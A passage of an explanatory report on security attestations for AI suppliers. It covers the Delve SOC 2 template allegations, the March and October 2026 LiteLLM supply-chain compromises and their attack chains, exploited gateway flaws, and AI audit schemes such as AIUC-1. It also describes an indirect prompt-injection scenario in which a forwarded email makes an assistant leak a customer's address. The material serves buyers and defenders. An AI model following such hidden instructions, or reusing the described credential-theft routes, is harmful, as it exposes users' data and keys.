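Delve responded on 20 March in *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that its platform collects information, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for the customer to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Customers may use their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve says the text overlaps because customers adopt a standard set of controls and the auditors provide the report templates. It describes the ready-made board minutes as starting points for customers to change.

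This is a reasonable explanation for similar descriptions and lists of controls, but a less convincing one for the test results. By Delve's account, the draft exists before the auditor tests anything, and Delve does not explain in its reply why the draft would already contain results. They could be placeholders that the auditor replaces later. If so, the dispute depends on whether auditors did replace them.

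DeepDelver says they did not, and that final reports matched the drafts apart from the auditor's digital signature. The article gives examples from two companies and asserts the same of the rest. An auditor could have tested a control and found nothing wrong, so an unchanged result does not quite prove that nobody tested it. But an auditor who had looked for contractors at a company without any would have had to change the text. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence than either side's published account, because they should show what each auditor examined and when.

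According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, Delve's founders released a video on 3 April blaming a "targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. By then Delve was no longer part of Y Combinator. One founder described this as "parting ways", while The Tech described it as a removal.

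Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* adds that the chief executive apologised to customers and said the company "grew too fast". He offered them free new audits and penetration tests, and announced a new network of auditors. Delve believes that the attacker became a customer under false pretences and copied internal data. If so, this may have been illegal, but it would not make the leaked drafts less genuine.

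The free audits could help customers who now doubt their reports, but a new auditor may not be able to repair an old Type 2 report. If nobody kept records of whether employees' laptops were encrypted last spring, the auditor can't test that now.

Delve also faces a civil claim over a data breach. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* reports on a proposed federal class action by five workers and job applicants of Mercor, a recruiting company. "Proposed" means a judge has yet to decide whether the five may represent everyone affected. They allege that Mercor and two of its suppliers, Delve and LiteLLM, negligently failed to protect personal information. LiteLLM was also a Delve customer. A court could decide the claim without settling whether Delve's customers had genuine audits.

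IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that those customers may themselves be liable if the reports they relied on are flawed. A company that told a hospital an auditor had checked its controls made that statement in its own name, even if it believed Delve.

### Which similarities are normal

Two careful accountants can write similar reports because they follow the same professional standards and often examine the same kinds of controls. The table shows when similar text should worry a reader.

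| What the reports share | Innocent explanation | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the opinion | Accountants follow a standard form | Someone wrote the opinion before the evidence was available |
| List of controls | Both companies use the same platform's standard list | The list includes tools that one company does not have |
| System description | Both companies rent the same cloud service | The text stays the same for a different cloud service |
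| Tests | Both accountants needed to examine the same kind of log | The sample is the same size for 5 employees as for 500 |
| Results | Neither accountant found an exception | Both reports contain the same unlikely result or the same misprint |

DeepDelver found several suspicious features in the drafts. The drafts described network security in the same words whichever cloud provider the customer used, with only the provider's name changed. One draft named one audit firm on the cover but had another firm's licence number under the opinion.

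Two exceptions show why readers should look at the tests separately from the description. One customer had replaced the template's description with a detailed account of its own security, which DeepDelver thought mostly accurate. But the tests and results were still the same as everyone else's, and they did not cover many of the measures the customer described. The report was therefore poor evidence of the company's security, even though that security may have been good.

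The other exception was a final report from a different audit firm for a well-known Delve customer. The description and controls came from Delve's template, but the tests and results seemed specific to the customer. DeepDelver accepts that this auditor did real work. The description still included measures the auditor had not tested, such as a secure route for remote access, so careful tests do not make the whole report reliable.

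### Why companies buy quick reports

The company under examination pays for its own SOC 2 report, usually because a customer has asked for one. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, purchasing departments demand the report, sales teams race to get it, and once it arrives everyone moves on. DeepDelver's company had quite a few large customers that did not look at its report. If customers check only that a report exists, the company gains nothing by paying for a better examination. Ross Anderson's argument about vendors choosing the least demanding laboratory applies to accountants too.

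Delve first quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000 for SOC 2. After the company mentioned a competitor, Delve lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have come to $30 an hour, half the hourly cost of a professional in Lin and colleagues' comparison. DeepDelver says the company received only an automated vulnerability scan.

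Platforms can make an examination cheaper without making it worse. An accountant who downloads account logs directly from the host's systems gets better evidence than one who collects dozens of screenshots. DeepDelver says Delve had only 14 integrations that did this, while Delve says it had more than 120.

The greater risk comes from platforms that also find the auditor. Most platforms aren't accounting firms and can't sign SOC 2 reports, so some refer customers to a network of firms that can. An auditor that gets most of its work from one platform may hesitate to fail that platform's customers. DeepDelver alleges that over 99% of Delve's customers used one of two audit firms in the previous six months. Delve replies that the firms in its network also work with other platforms.

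American accountants must be independent of the company they examine, in appearance as well as in fact, and must not take on its managers' responsibilities. The Journal of Accountancy warns that an accounting firm could compromise its independence by accepting an unrealistic deadline, or by taking referrals from a platform that promises favourable results. DeepDelver says Delve told customers that none of them had ever failed an audit. If every company passes, a pass doesn't help the retailer tell a good host from a bad one.

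### What peer review can detect

The accounting profession was worried about quick reports before DeepDelver's article appeared. The February 2026 issue of Journal of Accountancy, a magazine of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), reported warnings from several accountants who perform SOC 2 examinations. Dozens of software vendors were promising results in weeks or even hours, and some advertised networks that produced thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien, of the audit firm Schellman, said that readers could compare any five reports from some providers and find that only the client's logo differed. These accountants have a reason to criticise cheaper firms, which take business from them, but other people can repeat O'Brien's comparison.

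The AICPA checks this work mainly through peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm examine a selection of its past jobs, normally every three years. Reviewers can look at the working papers, which the firm's clients and their customers seldom see.

In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers that a single SOC 2 file was often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Reviewers should first find out how the audit firm uses outside platforms, whether its timetables are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client. If something looks wrong, they may select several reports, often about five, from different partners in the firm. They then compare these with each other and with earlier years, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

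A reviewer with only one file has nothing to compare it with. If half of a large firm's reports are copies of one template, a random selection of five will include at least two copies 81% of the time, so the reviewer has a good chance of noticing. If only a fifth are copies, the selection will include at least two just 26% of the time. Reviewers can improve these odds by choosing the jobs the firm finished fastest. AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026), dated 13 May, includes an article about the hours firms spend on SOC 2 work as a risk factor.

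Examinations that don't meet professional standards count as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality procedures or pay an outsider to review finished work. The AICPA planned to contact the leaders of scheduled SOC 2 reviews from 1 June. In some cases, an expert also checks the reviewer's conclusions.

Peer review is less likely to catch false evidence. DeepDelver says that Delve's customers submitted screenshots as proof that their laptops were secure, and that these showed no username or device number. A reviewer could criticise an auditor for accepting such a screenshot, but could not tell whose laptop it came from. Peer review also examines the accounting firm, not the platform, and a firm could avoid the comparison by varying the wording of equally empty reports.

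The retailer may wait a long time for any benefit. A review could come two years after the host's report, and a finding that the firm does poor work might not identify the host's report as one of the bad ones.

### What a reader can check

The retailer should start with the firm that signed the report. It can confirm the firm's licence with the state board of accountancy and ask for the firm's latest peer review. IANS also recommends asking whether the firm has a business relationship with the platform and how many clients it audits each year. If a firm's ten examiners each work 1,800 hours a year and the firm signs 1,000 reports, they can spend an average of at most 18 hours on each. Good software might speed up the work, but the retailer should ask how the firm tests a whole company in that time.

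Next, the retailer should check that the report covers the refund assistant and not just an older product from the same host. It should also check the dates, because a test period that ended last December doesn't cover a database installed in March. If the host claims that the report covers privacy, the accountant should have tested privacy controls. DeepDelver says that Delve's usual audit firm claimed to cover all five subjects in every Type 2 report, although the tests covered only security.

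The retailer can then read a few tests closely. For the control on departing employees, a good entry would give the sample size and state that the accountant compared leaving dates with account logs. An accountant who only asked a manager whether the accounts were closed on time has much weaker evidence. One or two exceptions, with an explanation of the host's response, can be a better sign than a perfect report because they show that the accountant looked for problems.

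A retailer can check some results against what it already knows. If the host announced a new head of security in April, a report that found no significant staff changes between January and June is wrong. A legal commentary on Mondaq advises readers to question "zero incidents" when it appears in the reports of dozens of companies. A retailer with several suppliers could compare two reports from the same auditor.

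The host's website is less useful. Many companies publish a "trust page" that lists their security measures. DeepDelver compared 322 of these pages for Delve customers that listed only SOC 2 as a framework, and 321 showed the same 51 controls. At DeepDelver's own company, the page showed every control as complete before anyone had started work.

Finally, the retailer can ask for the evidence behind a few of the controls that matter most to it, such as the latest penetration test report or a record of staff restoring a backup. DeepDelver's company had told potential customers that it had undergone a 200-hour penetration test, but it could not produce a report because the test had never taken place.

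## LiteLLM: two compromises of a company that held security attestations

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to language models from many companies. In March and October 2026, attackers published malicious versions that stole passwords and keys from the computers that ran them. These were supply-chain attacks, in which victims install the attacker's code because it comes from a supplier they trust. The company behind the gateway, also called LiteLLM, was advertising a SOC 2 Type 2 report during both attacks.

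### Why a gateway holds so many keys

Suppose the clothing retailer wants its refund assistant to use one company's model for difficult emails and another's cheaper model for simple ones. Each company gives the retailer a secret key and charges the retailer for any request that carries it. With LiteLLM, the retailer's developers write code for a single interface. The gateway translates each request, adds the matching key and sends it to the right company. It can also cap spending, apply guardrails and keep logs.

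Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that the LiteLLM gateway works with over 100 model providers and is in about a third of cloud environments, according to data from the security firm Wiz. It reads every prompt and reply, and may also hold credentials for internal tools. An attacker who controls it could read customers' emails, run models at the retailer's expense and perhaps reach the order database.

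On 18 March, LiteLLM reported that the gateway's logs could include readable API keys when a custom guardrail returned a whole request. Anyone with access to those logs could have copied the keys.

### The March compromise

The March attack began at Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known flaws. After a breach that it disclosed on 1 March, Aqua replaced its credentials over several days. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua thinks the attacker may have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones. On 19 March, attackers published malicious versions of Trivy.

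LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes its software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, and they believe it ran a malicious one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so Trivy could read these passwords although it did not need them.

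On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public site for installing Python software, and version 1.82.8 soon after. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they probably uploaded both without going through the pipeline. The source code on GitHub, where LiteLLM develops its software, was clean, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and server login keys, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.8, it also ran every time Python started, whether or not the user opened LiteLLM. TechInformed reports that Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the malware because a bug in it caused a crash. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed available longer.

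LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. An early account, Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, puts the block at about 13:38 UTC, which would mean they were available for three hours. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the software before 16:00 that day without specifying a version to check for the malware, and that is the safer cut-off. Customers who ran the company's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, were not affected because the image specified exact versions.

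In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data from the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. The domains' presence in the archive suggests that the stolen data spread widely, but doesn't prove that attackers entered those companies' networks. Trend Micro found that the campaign had not specifically targeted AI companies. LiteLLM used a tool that the attackers had already compromised, and its users' keys made the breach valuable.

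### What LiteLLM's attestations covered

In March, LiteLLM's website described the company as "SOC-2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified" and offered enterprise customers SOC 2 Type 1, SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 reports on request. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the earlier certification work. The allegations against Delve were already public, but the theft of LiteLLM's release passwords is not evidence for them, because a properly audited company could have made the same pipeline mistakes.

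On 30 March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek new SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 assessments using Vanta, another compliance platform, and was looking for independent auditors. The post did not mention Delve.

LiteLLM announced the new SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says that an independent auditor validated the report, but does not give the auditor's name, the period covered, or the date of the auditor's opinion, which may be earlier than the announcement. Customers can request the report through the company's trust page, and it should include all of these details.

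The announcement says the report completes the recertification promised in March, but that promise also included ISO 27001. In late November, LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* listed only SOC 2 Type 2 under audits and certifications. The ISO work may be unfinished, or the page may be incomplete. A buyer who needs the ISO 27001 certificate should ask LiteLLM for it.

### How one exposed key led to the October release

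On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. It contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, which the company used to run AI agents that propose code changes. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, says that staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but that nobody revoked the master key.

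Anyone who had copied the key before the file was overwritten could still use it. LiteLLM had replaced its own credentials after the March attack, so it knew how to replace a key. It had also just been harmed because Aqua had not fully replaced its credentials.

The agents needed GitHub access only to read some code and submit draft changes, but LiteLLM had given the platform a token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation. A token is a credential that lets a program act for a user. With this one, a program could control every repository and change the rules that protect them. The token also bypassed GitHub's usual request for a second proof of identity before sensitive changes.

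An attacker used the master key to enter the platform on 10 October, 136 days after the leak, and took the owner's token. The attacker then added code to internal repositories and used it to extract the secrets stored in LiteLLM's build system, including tokens belonging to two engineers.

The attacker next targeted the repository that controls releases, trying to make it build LiteLLM from another repository whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen. The change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and make the change.

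LiteLLM normally required an engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to one device in the office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could publish a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. Staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI had blocked it by 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20, about two hours and 40 minutes after the release, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to them. This time, the official Docker images did not protect anyone who downloaded the latest one.

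The company first suspected that the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal gateway, perhaps after exploiting a recently patched flaw. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* both reported this explanation. Wang's account replaced it two days after the attack. A customer who had relied on the first explanation might have checked for the wrong problem.

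The first statement also said that the attacker had to defeat several independent security controls. But Wang concedes that the owner's token alone could have removed the release restriction, which means the controls were not independent.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the number of victims was probably lower. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 23 million downloads a week, there would have been about 237,000 downloads across all versions while the malicious one was on PyPI. The malicious version would then account for only about a fifth of the total, perhaps because many users had specified an older version.

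The malware again ran whenever Python started. It looked for cloud credentials, browser passwords and the login files of coding assistants such as Claude and Codex. Within hours, the attacker was checking whether stolen Amazon accounts could run AI models, a step towards using the models at the victims' expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

### Which controls failed, and whether an auditor would test them

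Neither attack needed a prompt injection. A filter on the refund assistant's emails would not have stopped them, and a penetration test of the assistant would probably not have examined LiteLLM's release process. Ordinary controls for managing keys and software suppliers would have helped.

| What went wrong | Control that would have stopped it | Would a SOC 2 examination normally test it? |
|---|---|---|
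| The pipeline ran a malicious version of Trivy | Use an exact, checked copy of every tool | In part. Auditors look at how a company manages suppliers and changes, but seldom at each build tool |
| Trivy could read the release passwords | Run scans separately and create short-lived credentials only for publishing | In part. Auditors usually check which people can publish, but may not check which programs can |
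| Nobody revoked the master key | Keep the incident open until someone has confirmed that the old key no longer works | Yes, if the auditor's sample includes the incident |
| The agent platform held an owner's token | Give agents their own account, with permission only to propose changes | Yes in principle, if the platform is in scope and the company has listed the token |
| Code in an unapproved branch could read stored secrets | Release secrets only to approved code | Seldom in this detail |
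| One owner could switch off the approval rules | Require a second person to approve changes to the rules | In part. Auditors usually check that the rules exist, but may not test how an owner could bypass them |
| Any two engineers could publish a release | Keep the office device as an approver, and stop owners from removing it alone | Yes, but the company relaxed the rule six weeks after announcing its report |

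Specifying a version number alone might not have kept Trivy safe, because the attackers also redirected some of Trivy's existing version labels to malicious code. After March, LiteLLM planned to identify each tool by a fingerprint of its contents, so that any change to the code would change the fingerprint.

LiteLLM's fixes addressed the route the attackers took in March. IT-Administrator reports that by October the company was publishing from a private repository without stored PyPI passwords, signing its images, and requiring the office device for releases. The October attacker got around these measures by taking over the accounts that controlled them.

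The leaked master key may have been active during the period that LiteLLM's auditor examined. If that period began after the March announcement and lasted at least three months, it ended on or after 30 June, when the key still worked. But the period could have begun in June, after the May leak, and an auditor who samples incidents from June to August would not pick one from May.

Even if the leak was in the audit period, the auditor may not have examined it. If a company had 30 security incidents and the auditor chose five at random, any particular incident would have a one-in-six chance of being included. An auditor who did examine the leak might still miss the gap by checking only for a written response, which might exist because LiteLLM had identified the keys that needed revoking. Asking for proof that each key no longer worked would reveal the gap.

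A SOC 2 report can also cover only some of a company's systems. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), a SOC 2 Type 1 report on an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers one system, its "Production Inspect Action Platform". LiteLLM's report could similarly have left out the agent platform. In *May Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer called that platform "our biggest bet yet", but Wang described it in October as an experimental project. A company can easily leave an experiment out of an audit, even when the experiment holds a token that controls the main product.

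There is no public evidence that LiteLLM's auditor made a mistake. The auditor might have found the unrevoked key, listed it as an exception and still given a favourable opinion, or might have had no reason to look at the platform. A customer who gets the auditor's report can check whether it includes a test of how staff revoke exposed keys.

Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored signing key that an attacker could steal. This would probably not have stopped the October release, because the attacker controlled the pipeline that signed it. Paying an outside firm to look for weaknesses may help more, and LiteLLM announced in late November that the security company Trail of Bits had done such work.

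### Flaws that attackers have exploited

Shriki reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists a flaw in LiteLLM's gateway, CVE-2026-59822, in its public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The flaw affected connections that use MCP, the standard for linking models to tools.

The gateway accepted its own keys for these connections, as well as tokens from outside services such as GitHub. It treated any token it did not recognise as one that an outside service would check, and opened a session, so even the single letter "a" worked as a token. An attacker could then use any tools the gateway made available to everyone, which might include running database queries. Wiz confirmed that hundreds of gateways on the internet were vulnerable, and saw attackers exploit the flaw on its decoy systems.

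Wiz also found a serious flaw in a guardrail feature. LiteLLM let administrators write their own guardrails in Python, and an attacker with administrator access could use this to take full control of the server. That access was sometimes easy to get, because 9.6% of 3,074 public gateways (about 295) accepted the default master key or required no key at all. The catalogue does not list a customer's failure to change a default key, so the retailer has to check its own settings as well.

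CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection flaw in the LiteLLM code that checks API keys. SQL injection is an older kind of flaw, which programmers can prevent with parameterised queries. Attackers were exploiting this one within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*.

Waiting a day before installing each new version would have avoided both malicious releases, but waiting a week to install the fix for the SQL injection would have left a public gateway open to attack for more than five days. The retailer could wait a day or two for routine updates and install urgent security fixes sooner, after checking where they came from. In October, a valid signature proved little, but the build records for the Docker image named the repository with the extra hyphen, so software could have compared that name with the real one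 and rejected the image.

The retailer can also keep its gateway off the public internet, which makes a short delay less dangerous. It should give the gateway its own model keys with low spending limits, and keep a list of every other credential on the same computer. If it installs a malicious version, it will need that list quickly, because the October attacker began testing stolen credentials in about four and a half hours. IT-Administrator passes on LiteLLM's advice to delete the malicious files before running any Python command, since even checking the installed version can start the malware again. The retailer should then replace the credentials from a clean computer and confirm that each old one has stopped working.

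## Audits written for AI: AIUC-1, STAR for AI and ISO/IEC 42001

A thorough SOC 2 examination might have caught some of the mistakes behind the attacks on LiteLLM, but it is less likely to catch weaknesses in the AI itself. A supplier can have a clean report even if nobody has checked whether hidden text can redirect its agent, how the agent behaves after its model changes, or which actions it can take. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) made this criticism in August 2026 while promoting its own scheme, STAR for AI. Companies can also use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from a company that also offers insurance. In October 2026 the AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2, announced a joint offering with the company behind AIUC-1 and proposed changes to SOC 2.

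### What SOC 2 already allows

A company can already have its SOC 2 report cover AI, because it writes its own list of controls. The accounting firm Baker Tilly suggests restricting access to the model's code and data, logging the model's behaviour, and recording every change to the model. *SOC 2 for AI agents*, a guide from the vendor Roval AI, puts monitoring for prompt injection under an existing criterion about detecting unusual activity.

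CSA is still right that a company can leave all this out, and the clothing retailer would discover the omission only by reading its host's list of controls.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. The organisation decides which AI systems to include, assesses their risks and their effects on people, chooses measures and makes someone responsible for each. It must then check its own work and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls, but the organisation may leave out any of them if it explains why.

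An accredited certification body does the assessment. As with ISO/IEC 27001, a certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits each year. The audit firm Schellman (2026) was the first company approved by ANAB, an American accreditation body, to certify others against the standard. Certified companies include KPMG (2026) and Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors.

The assessor examines how well the organisation manages its risks, and the product may still have serious flaws. For example, the host might test the refund assistant every month, find that a false-approval email works in 4 of 60 trials, record the result and give a developer 30 days to fix the problem. The host could meet the standard throughout those 30 days even though customers could still get refunds they were not owed.

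Good management can still prevent some attacks. A company that tracks each security task to completion would be less likely to leave an exposed key active, as LiteLLM did.

### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

CSA's AI Controls Matrix, published in July 2025 and free to download, is much more detailed. It has 243 control objectives in 18 subject areas and extends an older CSA matrix for cloud services. It shows which companies share responsibility for each objective, such as the model's maker, the application's developer and the cloud provider. This is useful because suppliers can easily assume that someone else has dealt with a problem. The model's maker, for instance, cannot repair the order lookup that gave Ana's address to Ben.

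Companies use STAR for AI to show that they follow the matrix. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire and publishes its answers in CSA's registry. Nobody outside the company has to check them, although a false answer could embarrass the company later. Level 2 adds outside assessment and builds on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A buyer should ask a Level 2 company whether the assessor checked its answers about the product being bought or mainly looked at how the company manages AI.

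### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025. According to Schellman, AIUC's founders came from Anthropic, and they developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE and CSA. AIUC-1 now competes with CSA's own scheme, STAR for AI.

The first version of AIUC-1 had roughly 50 requirements under six headings: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

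According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that performs AIUC-1 audits, an outside auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC then issues the certificate. AI Era's *AIUC-1* points out that this differs from SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, where the firm that does the audit also issues the result.

Of these schemes, AIUC-1 is the closest to a security test. An auditor who reads the refund tool's code might notice that it never checks the amount. Schellman says AIUC also tests each agent's behaviour every quarter, whereas most SOC 2 examinations are yearly. A host that changes its prompts every week would still make about 13 changes between quarterly tests.

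Few companies have certificates so far, and those that do tend to announce that they are the first in their field. AI Era lists Intercom's support agent as certified, and it names UiPath as the first in enterprise automation and ElevenLabs as the first in voice AI. Fieldguide says it is the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to be certified, and KPMG says it is the first of the Big Four accounting firms.

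The number of tests is hard to interpret. UiPath's assessment covered more than 2,000 scenarios, and KPMG's product went through more than 900 tests on several subjects, including false answers, unsafe content and prompt injection. If 225 of KPMG's tests were prompt injections and none succeeded, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 1.3%, by the formula used for the refund assistant.

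An attacker might also use a kind of attack that the tests did not include. Schellman describes the tests as scenarios drawn from real incidents. They resemble the fixed lists of old attacks against which many of the twelve published defences looked strong. If AIUC adapts its attacks to each agent's replies, its results are better evidence of security. The retailer should ask whether it does, how many attacks succeeded, and how many successful attacks AIUC allows before it refuses a certificate.

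| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | AICPA | ISO and IEC | CSA | AIUC |
| Subject | Controls over a service | How an organisation manages AI | An AI service, compared with the matrix | One agent or system of agents |
| Requirements | General criteria; the company writes its own controls | Management rules and 38 listed controls | 243 control objectives | About 50 in the first version |
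| Assessor | Independent accountant | Accredited certification body | The company at Level 1; an outsider at Level 2 | Outside auditor, with attacks by AIUC |
| Usual frequency | Yearly | Yearly checks, renewal every three years | Level 2 relies on a certificate with yearly checks | Behaviour tests every quarter |

Neither Schellman nor Sensiba gives a price for AIUC-1 in its announcement, so a company has to ask for quotes. A company can save some money by combining audits. Sensiba says that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse some of their work for AIUC-1, particularly on governance and data security. Sensiba sells both audits, but the overlap is plausible because both cover how a company runs its AI.

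### How each scheme would treat one hidden instruction

Suppose Ana receives a fake delivery notice and forwards it to the refund assistant to ask whether it is genuine. The notice contains an indirect prompt injection that makes the model look up her order and leak her home address through an image in its reply, as in EchoLeak.

The table shows what the host could offer as evidence that it resists such attacks.

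| Scheme | Evidence the assessor might accept | How the attack could still work |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Records that staff reviewed prompt-injection alerts on the days the accountant sampled | The filter missed the notice, so there was no alert to review |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A risk assessment that covers the attack, and proof that staff carried out the chosen measure | The host chose a weak filter or decided to accept the risk |
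| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The host's own written answer about how it checks inputs and outputs | The answer is true of typed messages but not of forwarded emails |
| AIUC-1 | A review of the code, settings and logs, and the results of AIUC's attacks | AIUC did not attack through forwarded emails, or the host later changed the code |

Auditors would accept good records of a measure that does not work well under both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. The SOC 2 evidence is particularly weak because the accountant can sample only the alerts that the filter raised. The evidence would be better if the host's listed control were a monthly test of the assistant with forwarded emails, because the accountant could then read the results.

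AIUC-1 is the most likely to reveal the flaw, provided AIUC sends its hidden text in forwarded emails, as the attacker did.

Whichever certificate the host has, the retailer can also ask for the results of sending notices like Ana's to the assistant, and for the code that removes outside images from its replies. Technical standards such as OWASP AISVS and ETSI EN 304 223 set requirements for the product itself.

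### What the AICPA did in October 2026

The AICPA announced its offering with AIUC on 18 October and its proposal for new SOC 2 criteria on 28 October, according to the news list on its *Audit & Assurance* page. The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The combination makes sense because a SOC 2 examination can check whether the host revokes exposed keys, which was LiteLLM's problem, and AIUC-1 can check whether hostile text controls the agent.

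*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AICPA and AIUC call their certification the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. "Comprehensive" is a strong claim for any security assessment, and "independent" needs some qualification because AIUC owns the standard, tests the agent by attacking it and offers the insurance.

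The proposed criteria could affect many more companies, because they would change SOC 2 itself. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove unnecessary ones and add "points of focus" on AI. Points of focus are examples that help a company and its auditor decide whether the company meets a criterion. The new ones cover:

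- governance of AI and monitoring of models;
- prompt manipulation and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from;
- management of training data;
- disclosure of AI-generated output;
- risks from automated decisions.

This list addresses much of CSA's criticism, but points of focus are not compulsory. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls can leave some out if the company and the auditor conclude that the controls substantially meet the criterion. An earlier edition of AICPA's *trust services criteria* (2020) says that applying the criteria takes judgement. Unless the AICPA changes this approach, a host could meet the new criteria with a brief policy on prompt manipulation, without testing its assistant by attacking it. The retailer would at least have a stronger reason to ask why the report contains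 no such test.

The AICPA will accept comments on the draft changes until 15 January 2027. If it approves them, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. A host that starts an examination in early December 2027 could still use the current criteria, and its customers might rely on that report for much of 2028.

In November the AICPA also proposed new rules for how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). Readers rely on the description to know what the accountant examined. If a company describes the refund assistant as "customer support software" and leaves out that a model can issue refunds, the retailer may not notice that the accountant never tested those refunds.

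CSA's criticism therefore still applies to ordinary SOC 2 reports. Suppliers can now address it by paying for the combined assessment or adding AI controls to their own lists, but nothing yet requires them to do either.

Accountants also gain from this new work. In June 2025, the Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell assurance on AI. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a report in which the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart presented such work as an opportunity for the profession but noted a lack of suitable criteria. The AICPA is now helping to supply those criteria. The prospect of this work gives the profession a reason to prefer criteria that accountants can assess without hiring many security testers, though that doesn't make the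 criteria bad.

### Who is qualified to audit an agent

KPMG lists the audit team's skills as something to consider when a SOC 2 examination involves AI. An accountant experienced in checking payroll records and access lists may not know that text in a forwarded email can control an AI agent.

ISACA, a professional body for technology auditors, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). According to Data Centre Solutions' *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*, the credential covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and AI auditing tools and techniques. Candidates must already be certified public accountants or certified internal auditors, or hold ISACA's qualification for information systems auditors.

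That entry rule ensures some knowledge of auditing, such as how to choose a sample or judge evidence, but a candidate could qualify without ever having attacked an application. The retailer should treat the AAIA as a sign that an auditor understands AI controls. It should look for practical testing experience or a credential such as OffSec's OSAI+ when choosing someone to break into the assistant.

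AIUC instead approves whole audit firms. Sensiba received provisional approval in the summer of 2026, then carried out an audit while AIUC watched. This let AIUC see how Sensiba worked, which is better evidence than an exam result. But the client was Cresta, a customer-service AI company that Sensiba describes as "an ideal client" and very serious about security. The audit therefore didn't show whether Sensiba would refuse to pass a company that was careless about security.

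AIUC approves the auditors for AIUC-1, and it also has a commercial interest in having enough of them, because it earns more if more agents go through the process. For ISO/IEC 42001, a national body such as ANAB accredits the firms that certify companies, and it does not sell the certificates.

### Whether insurers will demand real security

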